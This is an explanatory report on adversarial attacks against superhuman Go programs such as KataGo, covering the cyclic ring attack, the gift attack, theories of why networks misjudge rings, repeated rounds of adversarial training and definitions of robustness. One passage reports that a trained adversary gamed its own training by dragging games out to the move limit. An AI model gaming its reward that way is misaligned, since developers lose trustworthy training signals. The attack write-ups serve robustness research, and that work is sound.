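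The reports that give these conditions do not name the KataGo network, say how many visits it made per move, or mention any rule allowing or banning known exploits. The network matters because the KataGo project had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022, so a recent version would have differed from the one Pelrine beat.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's opening surprised him, and he said his preparation was useless within two moves. At move 90 he made a small mistake, which KataGo exploited at once, and he eventually lost a large group. He told reporters he had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middle game and then hold out until the endgame.

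Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he planned to protect his starting lead with an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long standard sequence that settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. In the middle of the game he thought for a while that he was losing, but he found the right reply and played the endgame accurately.

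Shin's choice of opening makes this game slightly harder to classify. In the 2023 forum discussion, Wang and colleagues had named the Flying Dagger as an earlier weakness of Go programs. They said developers had since added specific countermeasures, so nobody could use it to beat a program like KataGo consistently. Shin may have hoped to benefit from that history, but he reportedly chose the opening to shrink the board, and he still had to fight for the win.

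Shin won the calmer third game by 11.5 points. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (Hong Kong Economic Journal), citing the news agency Yonhap, describes it as a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle of the game (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The Korean newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) also credits a territorial strategy that avoided battles (*AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’*, 2026).

As far as the reports show, these wins came from ordinary strong play. None of the reports describes a captured ring, and the margins were small compared with the 83.5 points by which the adversary won the game that Pelrine analysed. KataGo also outplayed Shin in both games he won. If he started 18.5 points ahead, it recovered 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third. He would have played differently without the handicap, but the scores support his view that he could not have won an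 even match.

Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, yet he could give KataGo nine stones and still win because he knew about a position that it misjudges. Shin needed a two-stone start because he was trying to match KataGo at Go. He won 2–1, but three games are too few to show how often he would win with that start. The 95% interval for his true win rate runs from about 9% to 99%.

### What does "superhuman" mean?

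The usual meaning is strength against ordinary opponents. Let u(π, q) be the average score of a program π against an opponent q, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If w(q) is the share of games that the program plays against q, its average score is

S(π) = Σ w(q) · u(π, q), summed over all opponents q

When Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman, they mean that its estimated Elo rating, which reflects game results, is far above the best human's. Shin's match supports their claim, since Shin, the best human player, needed a head start and still lost a game.

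A stricter meaning is that no human can beat the program. That depends on its lowest score against anyone in the set H of human players:

W(π) = min u(π, q), over all q in H

A program's average score against people can be much higher than its lowest score against any one person. Suppose a program plays 1,000 people equally often. It beats 999 of them every time, but the last person knows the cyclic attack and wins 90% of their games. The program's average score is (999 × 1 + 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.9991, and its lowest score is 0.1.

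*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the stricter meaning. Its author argues that strong human players can now beat the strongest programs, so people should stop talking about Go as they do about chess, where people can no longer beat the best machines. The post originally said that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, a far higher standard than beating every human. The author acknowledged that readers disliked the wording and changed the title.

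A more substantial reply was that people had not really beaten KataGo by themselves, because they were carrying out a strategy that a training algorithm had found using up to 14% as much compute as went into KataGo. The author compared this to preparing for a game against Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top chess player. If a challenger wins with a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings, the challenger has beaten Carlsen, whether the refutation came from a computer, a friend or a book that Carlsen had not read. The author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the source of the knowledge does not affect the score.

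The commenter answered that ordinary preparation is much more limited. If someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program on the answers, their claim to have beaten him would be doubtful, because at some point the program is playing rather than the person.

That point matters less for Pelrine, because no engine chose his moves. He also was not repeating a memorised line, as a chess player with a prepared refutation might. Wang and colleagues stress that the adversary found a general strategy that people can understand and adapt. Pelrine had to build a new ring in each game against a program that was free to play elsewhere, so it seems fair to count these as human wins. But unlike Carlsen, who would abandon a refuted opening after a loss or two, a frozen network can lose in the same way indefinitely.

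Under the stricter meaning, whether a program is superhuman depends partly on what people know about it. The 2022 network would have qualified while nobody knew about its blind spot and failed once Pelrine had learned the attack, even though its weights had not changed. A claim that no human can beat a program is therefore only as reliable as the search for ways to beat it, and years of normal use by professionals and amateurs had not uncovered this attack.

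A program can also be measured against perfect play by replacing the set H with every possible opponent. Its score then falls short of a perfect player's by exactly its exploitability. KataGo does very badly on this measure, scoring 0.027 or less at 4,096 visits, but human professionals do no better. If even the top-ranked player cannot win an even game against KataGo, then every human's lowest score is close to zero. Exploitability therefore cannot show whether people or KataGo are better at Go. The difference is that a professional loses to a much stronger program, while KataGo also loses to an adversary that a novice can beat.

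## Why does KataGo misjudge circular groups?

KataGo judges most fights over surrounded groups better than any human, including fights far more complicated than those over circular groups, so a general weakness at capturing stones cannot explain its defeats. The main proposed explanations are that its network counts liberties by a method that fails on loops, that circular groups are too rare in its training games, and that its type of network cannot process the whole board at once.

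### The ring itself sets off the mistake

David Wu, KataGo's developer, tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the stones inside. Wu reported this in 2023 under the name polytope, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

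The team that found the cyclic attack also compared boards that were even more alike. In one hand-made position, changing the colour of one or two stones breaks the ring without affecting the score, the number of liberties any group has, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently.

These comparisons count against the explanation that the capture is simply too many moves ahead for the network to predict. A commenter suggested this in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about FAR AI's later experiments. If every group has the same liberties on both boards, the capture should be about equally far away on both, but the network misjudges only the board with the ring. Distance does, however, help the attack survive KataGo's search.

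### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network processes a board. Each layer computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels only one point per layer. The network therefore needs many layers to add up the liberties along a long group. Wu thinks training could easily produce a simple method in which each point passes on the number of liberties found so far in each direction.

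A small example shows how this could go wrong. Number the stones of a group in order, and let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, with no liberty shared between stones. At each step, every stone's point passes one running total forwards and another backwards:

aᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ + aᵢ₋₁(t)

bᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ + bᵢ₊₁(t)

All totals start at 0. After t steps, the estimate at stone i for the whole group is ℓᵢ + aᵢ₋₁(t) + bᵢ₊₁(t), the stone's own liberties plus the totals from both sides.

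The smallest solid ring around a square of four stones contains 12 stones. Suppose that stones 1, 5 and 9 have one liberty each and the others have none, so the ring has three liberties. The table compares this ring with a straight line of 12 stones that has liberties at the same three stones. Both columns give the estimate at stone 1.

| Steps | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
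| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 |

On the line, the estimate reaches the correct value of 3 and stays there, because the totals stop at the ends. On the ring, the totals keep circulating in both directions and count the same liberties repeatedly. After 16 steps, a group that the opponent could capture in three moves appears to need nine. A program with that estimate would give defence a low priority, which is consistent with KataGo playing elsewhere on the board while its ring loses liberties.

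The method works on any group shaped like a tree, which may branch but never joins up with itself. For a ring, the network would also have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers often forget this check too, so their code works on trees but fails on loops. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes come up constantly.

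One commenter doubted that this fully explained the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo solves those problems except when there is a large ring. That is evidence that the ring triggers the error, but it doesn't show that the network is double-counting. The network could instead have learned to treat large rings as safe because most of the rings in its training games were safe for other reasons.

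Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, or at least that convolutions and scarce data were the main reasons. He said he had no explicit evidence for the counting method itself.

### Traces inside the network

The team that found the attack looked for the mistake in the network's activations. Each layer of KataGo's 2022 network computes 256 board-sized grids of activations, called channels. The team compared the activations for pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken.

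In layer 25, the two positions produced fairly similar activations. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, even far from the altered stone. The same channels stood out in the hand-made position, in a position from a researcher's own game against KataGo, and in one based on a game by the adversary. In the last position, the ring was safe anyway, and the difference was fainter. As a check, the researchers also altered a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and found nothing unusual in those channels.

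The researchers then compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on some ring positions. The same channels in layer 26 had changed. The two networks differed little up to about layer 11 and differed markedly only from about layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22, so the mistake seems to arise well into the network's computation. This is consistent with a count that builds up over many layers, but many other computations would also take that many.

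A channel that recorded which player was winning would produce much the same pattern. It would change across the whole board when completing the ring reversed the network's evaluation, and change less when the ring was safe. The researchers warn that layer 26 may show an effect of the problem rather than its source. They suggest intervening on these channels. If changing them corrected the evaluation of rings without affecting other evaluations, that would be much stronger evidence that they cause the misjudgment.

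Identifying the actual counting method is harder. In the 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's internals said one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but made little progress. She still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

### Dangerous rings are rare in training

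Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. At a rate of 0.1%, about 57,000 of the 57 million self-play games used to train the 2022 network would have contained such a ring, but Wu thinks the true rate was much lower.

The network would have had to learn many different kinds of fight from those games. Rings vary in size, and they may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, the stones outside may be short of liberties, and the fight may involve one or more kos. Wu notes that ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Self-play explores ordinary races fairly well because they come up all the time. A person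 can apply what they know about ordinary races to a ring by counting its liberties as usual, but little of KataGo's knowledge seems to carry over.

Rarity would also explain why training does not correct a faulty count. If a share p of training positions contain a dangerous ring, the average loss that training tries to reduce is

L = (1 − p) · L_ordinary + p · L_ring

Suppose p is 0.001 and a correct method would lower L_ring by 0.5. The average loss would fall by only 0.0005. If the extra computation left less capacity for everything else and so raised L_ordinary by slightly more than 0.0005, training would favour the faulty method. These numbers are invented, but Wu similarly argues that a correct method would probably be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, while helping in very few games.

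Later training supports the explanation that KataGo misjudged rings because they were rare in its self-play games. The KataGo project began to start a few tenths of a percent of these games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, Wu reported, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. The original network had therefore lacked examples it could have learned from, at least for some kinds of ring.

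### Are convolutions to blame?

ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai all lose to the cyclic attack, and all use convolutional networks, as KataGo does. The closed-source programs Golaxy and FineArt probably use them too. If information can move only one board point per layer in these networks, a network that lets it move further might judge circular groups correctly.

The team behind the attack first tried larger kernels, but these did not help. A kernel is the block of neighbouring points that a layer combines, so a larger one carries information further in each layer. The test was weak because the team trained the networks on old KataGo games, which contained few circular groups, and a network with larger kernels may still give more weight to nearby information.

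Transformers offer a cleaner test because every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. When the question came up in 2023, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points, but kept the same inputs and output heads. They trained the program only on games it played against itself, so the data could not carry over mistakes from a convolutional program. Training started with 4 layers, moved up to 8 and then 16, and took 563 GPU-days.

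The resulting player was strong, although it needed much more search than KataGo. With 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the human record of 3,877. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rose to 3,974. A slightly weaker version, which split the same number of visits across 64 threads, reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack's website, it beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and Ryan Li by 4. It lost the other game, also against Li, after mishandling the Flying Dagger opening.

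The transformer still misjudged rings. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the transformer, using 409 GPU-days. The new version won 78% of games when the transformer had 65,536 visits, a superhuman setting. It won by building a small group inside the ring and filling most of the board with stones. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at the same number of visits and found it the easiest of the newer programs to attack.

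For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program under similar conditions. The adversary made for the transformer also beat this program, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. The convolutional program became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

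Both programs became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. This may be because self-play strengthens the mistake, or because stronger programs make fewer defensive moves that they don't clearly need. Such moves often saved an early KataGo checkpoint when the original adversary was still attacking large groups of any shape. A stronger program may therefore lose to the attack more often without being any worse at judging the danger.

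Tseng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a ring they constructed on an 11 by 11 board, in a position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. More search also helped here, reducing the figure for the original position to 6.5% with 2,048 visits.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, close to the 12 by 12 size at which the original adversary's wins against KataGo start. This suggests that the problem is not that 16 layers are too few to trace a large ring, because the transformer should then do noticeably better than convolutional programs on small boards, where there is less to trace. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another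 design would solve the problem.

The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without convolutional layers, though convolutions may still make a difference. The result is also consistent with a broader version of Wu's idea. A transformer could also learn to add up liberties without recording which stones it had counted, because this method is simpler and nearly always gives the right answer.

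### A mixed network makes fewer mistakes

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network that alternates between the two designs, with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks of layers, to a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human amateurs and professionals on the Tygem server, so the difference between them comes from the design.

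The researchers first had both networks predict who would own the stones in 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo that contained rings. A prediction of 1 means certainly Black and −1 means certainly White, so predicting 0, or undecided, for every stone would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which means it made confident but wrong predictions for many of the stones. The mixed network's error was 1.07, slightly worse than predicting 0 for every stone.

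Ju and colleagues then took a position from each of those 24 games, with the ring already on the board, and had each network play the adversary from it 30 times. The adversary won 70.4% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.9% of its 720 against the mixed one. The mixed network also read ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. In one of the ring games, part of its transformer gave most weight to White stones all over the board that would survive to the end. That is only one chosen example, but it fits the idea that the network was combining information from distant parts of the board.

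The reduction in losses is large, but it was measured against a fixed adversary that had trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against this adversary, but lost most of its games to a version trained against the transformer. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so that network may be equally easy to defeat.

### More than one cause

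Convolutions appear not to be the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. They think a program that plays only itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on circular ones. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* leaves open whether the cause is self-play or something in the strategy of Go.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network is evidence against the first of these suggestions, because it learned from human games without any self-play and still badly misjudged rings. The comparison with KataGo is not exact, since the network was much smaller and its test games began in positions that suited the adversary, but it suggests that self-play is not necessary for the mistake. One relevant similarity between human games and self-play games is that dangerous rings hardly ever occur in either.

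Rarity is therefore the explanation with the broadest support, but it cannot be the only one. Ju and colleagues' two networks were trained on exactly the same games, and one lost about three times as often as the other. A network's design affects which methods it learns easily, and the data determine whether training ever corrects a bad one. Wu's faulty count could be a bad method that is easy to learn and that the data do little to correct. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has shown that KataGo's network actually counts this way.

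A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described how a limit in the network's design could also combine with the cycles that game theorists expect from simple self-play. If the network cannot learn to recognise rings in general, training would only teach it to defend against them where attackers have been building them. An attacker who keeps building rings in the top left corner would eventually be stopped there, but could then move to the top right, where the network is still vulnerable. By the time the network has adapted to that, it may have forgotten how to defend the top left.

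## Does training on the attacks make the victim safe?

Adversarial training adds games or positions from known attacks to the victim's training. It protects the victim well against those attacks. But researchers have tested it on a simulated runner, on three successive KataGo networks and through nine rounds of attack and defence, and each time a newly trained adversary beat the defended victim.

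### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried this defence in You Shall Not Pass by training two copies of the runner further. One copy played only against the adversary. The other played against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game.

The adversary had won 87% of games against the original runner, but it won only about 10% against both copies. However, the copy trained only on the adversary lost the ability to play against the normal blocker. The other copy kept most of this ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. This fits the idea that the original runner relied on cues that help against a normal opponent, since a runner that learns to ignore those cues would play somewhat worse against one.

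The researchers then repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They too lay on the floor, but they tripped the runner, which the first adversary had never touched. Gleave and colleagues saw this as partial progress, because an attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner. They hoped that repeated retraining would protect against a wider range of adversaries.

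### Ring positions in KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides, so the training did not require an adversary. The developers later added ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

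Training on the attacks worked well against the original adversary, which had won every test game against the 2022 network playing without search. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's website, the KataGo network of May 2023, also playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary. With 32 visits per move, it won all 50 test games.

The team behind the attack then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended networks. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. The second figure comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

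Tseng and colleagues next attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much training on ring positions as the May network. They gave the retrained adversary another 1,098 GPU-days of training, regularly switching the victim to KataGo's newest network. The adversary then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

This adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence blocked many versions of the attack and forced the adversary to specialise. The attack was also harder for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it, which may have caused KataGo to miss the danger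 to the ring.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned a new attack that won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider that network superhuman. They call this the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

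Suppose KataGo plays White and Black has a dead group with only one eye. White already has a single stone beside the place where Black needs a second eye.

1. White adds another stone next to its first one, which gains nothing.
2. Black captures both stones by playing a single stone.
3. White would like to capture that stone in return. But doing so would restore the board to how it was before step 1, which the positional superko rule forbids.
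4. White has to play elsewhere. Black then completes a second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

White could escape by first making a threat elsewhere that Black had to answer, which would change the board and make the recapture legal. The attacker therefore tries to leave KataGo with few threats. A variant of the rule called situational superko forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. It would allow the immediate recapture in step 3, but White would still gain nothing from the exchange.

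*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the attack's website, describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it offered a gift that revived one of the adversary's groups, but still seemed to be ahead. A second gift at move 366 put the adversary ahead, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Yet David Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's raw outputs for these positions. He notes that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape used in the gift attack also arises fairly often in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, so superko does not apply and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network learned that the shape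 is harmless and never learned the rare exception.

The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which helps explain why search corrects it more easily than the misjudgement of rings. The adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. Pelrine carried out the gift attack against KataGo at 1 visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the gift. He could set up the necessary shapes, but the attacker must also make the gift look attractive without causing KataGo to search that part of the board thoroughly.

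The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions it creates, which suggests that the weakness was not new. The adversary had probably learned to lead one particular network into those positions.

The adversary also exploited its own training by dragging out games with long ko fights until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers reduced the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, and then to zero by penalizing them more than any ordinary loss.

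### A larger ring

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training. By May 2024, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising, but the researchers stopped because training against a victim with so much search had come to require a lot of compute. The new adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring than the original.

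Those 293 GPU-days were less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim, although the attacker also benefited from 3,378 GPU-days of earlier training. People also found this version easier to learn. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

Wu explains that fights over rings vary so much that the network has many separate weaknesses, and an adversary that has found one that works gains little by finding another. Each attack therefore reveals only one or two of the network's mistakes. Training on positions from that attack corrects those but may leave many others.

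### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had used few ring positions and waited for other people to find new attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then trained the victim and the adversary in turn for nine rounds.

In the first half of each round, the victim learned to beat the latest adversary, whose network stayed fixed. The victim played 18% of its training games against this adversary and the other 82% against itself, to maintain its general strength. It learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game gave it about twice as much data as a game against the adversary. The share of its data that came from self-play was therefore

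(0.82 × 2) / (0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 1) ≈ 0.90

In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80% or less often made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, while a share of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

Once the victim stopped improving, the researchers froze its network and trained the adversary against it. They gave the victim more visits as the adversary improved. A round ended when the adversary was winning most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its compute budget. This method doesn't require experts to write positions by hand, so developers could also use it for tasks they understand less well than Go.

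Every victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data contained games from every previous round. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though each faced a weak player with one basic plan.

All nine new adversaries still attacked rings. Some left a large group inside the ring and others a small one, and two built groups that involved one or more kos. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

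The last adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played in training.

This adversary had an advantage because it had trained against every version of the victim. An outside attacker would normally see only the finished program, so the researchers trained two more adversaries without exposing them to any of the intermediate versions. *Iterated adversarial training*, also on the attack's website, describes how these two adversaries play.

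One of them started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These connections are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can play at the other. The adversary threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it, which uses up the ring's second-to-last liberty. The adversary then captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

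This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which opens by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Even without any search of their own, both won at least 13% of games, so their wins at 512 visits did not come only from searching more than the victim.

The nine rounds therefore made the victim harder for a new adversary to beat when the victim searched a lot. Neither new adversary came close to the original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. But the adversary from the ninth round beat the final victim at 4,096 visits, so these results don't show that it is safe at that level of search. Progress in training is also hard to predict, as the sudden jump in the original adversary's win rate showed.

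Some earlier rounds had also made the victims look safer than they were. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims when those victims used 16 or more visits. The ninth-round adversary later beat all three victims, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining strategies that had little room to improve.

The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, though it was still far stronger than any human.

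### Why attacks cost more to find than to fix

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The difference was greatest in the fourth round, when training took 8 GPU-days for the victim and 1,195 for the adversary.

Most of the difference came from how long the adversaries had to train. They took 3,587 million training steps, compared with 256 million for the victims, and each step cost about 1.3 times as much:

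(3,587 / 256) × 1.3 ≈ 18

The victim had the easier task because it already played Go very well and the adversary exploited the same weakness in game after game. The adversary had to find a strategy that worked against a network that had just learned to resist its best one, and then make it work against more search. Search also slowed the adversary's training games. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against a victim that used very few search visits.

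Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though an attack that takes months of computing to find may take only days to defend against. Developers can only fix weaknesses that someone has found. A developer who wants to close every gap in advance therefore has to find the attacks as well as defend against them, while an attacker needs only one attack that works.

They still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but this would require a much more efficient way to produce different kinds of attack. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

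### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judge the defended programs by three definitions of robustness. A program is *human-robust* if it does not make serious mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In the hypothetical test for this, an all-knowing observer can choose any moments in a game to hand the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The improvement must be intentional because a person can also stop an attack by luck. For example, beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which could break up an attack they hadn't noticed.

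None of the defended Go programs meets this standard. Against most of the cyclic attacks, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring. Against the gift attack, an amateur would keep the two stones. Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can find these defences almost every time.

The second definition, *training-compute robustness*, measures how much it costs to train a successful adversary:

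C(π, p) = the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games

The adversary may not use more compute per move than the program π. Nobody can try every method of attack, so an experiment can give only an upper limit on C. At p = 0.5, C can never exceed the compute used to train π, because a copy of π would win half its games. The table therefore gives C for the main attacks as a share of π's training compute, counting any earlier training that the adversary inherited.

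| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Share of victim's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
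| Nine-round victim | Bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |

The first figure is 10% rather than the 14% given earlier for the original attack because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the 2022 network's training compute.

*Beyond the Board* says that the new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits this is true in absolute terms. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network had used 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original. But the compute used to train the victim had almost doubled over the same period, so the attack took slightly less compute relative to its target. Nine rounds of training did better by this measure, since the attack that won at 4,096 visits took 26% as much compute as the victim. That figure comes from the only adversary known to win there,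 though, and an attack that needs less compute may exist.

Under the third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, a program lacks robustness if extra search helps it less against an adversary than against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The researchers compare how quickly the program starts to beat each opponent as its search increases.

How much extra search helps depends on the attack. Eight times as much search cut the bamboo-joint adversary's win rate against the nine-round victim from 81% to 4%, and the gift attack's win rate also fell quickly. But sixteen times as much search reduced the larger-ring adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network only from 75% to 56%. Extra search helped each defended network less against at least one opponent than against a copy of itself. Replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer did not solve this problem either.

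The definitions fit the runner less well. The third doesn't apply because the runner doesn't search, and nobody has compared its decisions with a person's. It did poorly on the definition based on training compute, because the attack method that beat the original runner after a small fraction of the runner's training time also beat the retrained copies.

### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers kept working on its blind spots after these tests. *KataGo's Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, notes that one privately tuned network may lack some fixes for blind spots and misjudged positions, because training to fix these problems was continuing through 2025. The page does not specify which weaknesses the fixes address.

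KataGo's network design has also changed. According to its training site, the first official version to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026. The project added transformers to its main training run on 25 August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The small transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated is a poor guide to how the new networks would do, because it had never trained on KataGo's special ring positions.

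Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic or gift attacks against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The 2024 results did not cover KataGo's strongest networks either. The project began releasing a larger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their modified software could not run it.

KataGo's ratings cannot show whether training on the attacks makes it safe, because they come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, none of which has trained to trap the others in rings. A network could therefore gain hundreds of rating points and still misjudge rings. Ke Jie's remarks of August 2026 are also inconclusive, because the account of them does not specify a version of KataGo.

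Training a new adversary against a current KataGo network would be a better test than running the old adversaries, though running the old ones would be easier. A KataGo win against the old adversaries would be weak evidence of safety, because the defended networks had already learned to beat the attacks they trained on. When researchers last trained a new adversary, against the May 2024 network, the adversary won more than half of its games at 65,536 visits.

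## Are agents in other games, or trained by other methods, harder to exploit?

KataGo's developers kept self-play and added positions from known attacks. Other researchers changed the training method, and for one two-player form of poker this produced a strategy that loses almost nothing even to a perfect opponent. They could confirm this by exact calculation, which nobody can do for Go. In games as large as Go, researchers have to estimate exploitability by attacking the agent. For several famous systems, the best-known evidence comes only from matches against people.

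### Exact and estimated exploitability

Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response at every point of the game, which can mean working through the whole game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) compares the sizes of some well-known games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, and researchers completed the exact calculation for it in 2011. The no-limit version, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160, in the same range as Go.

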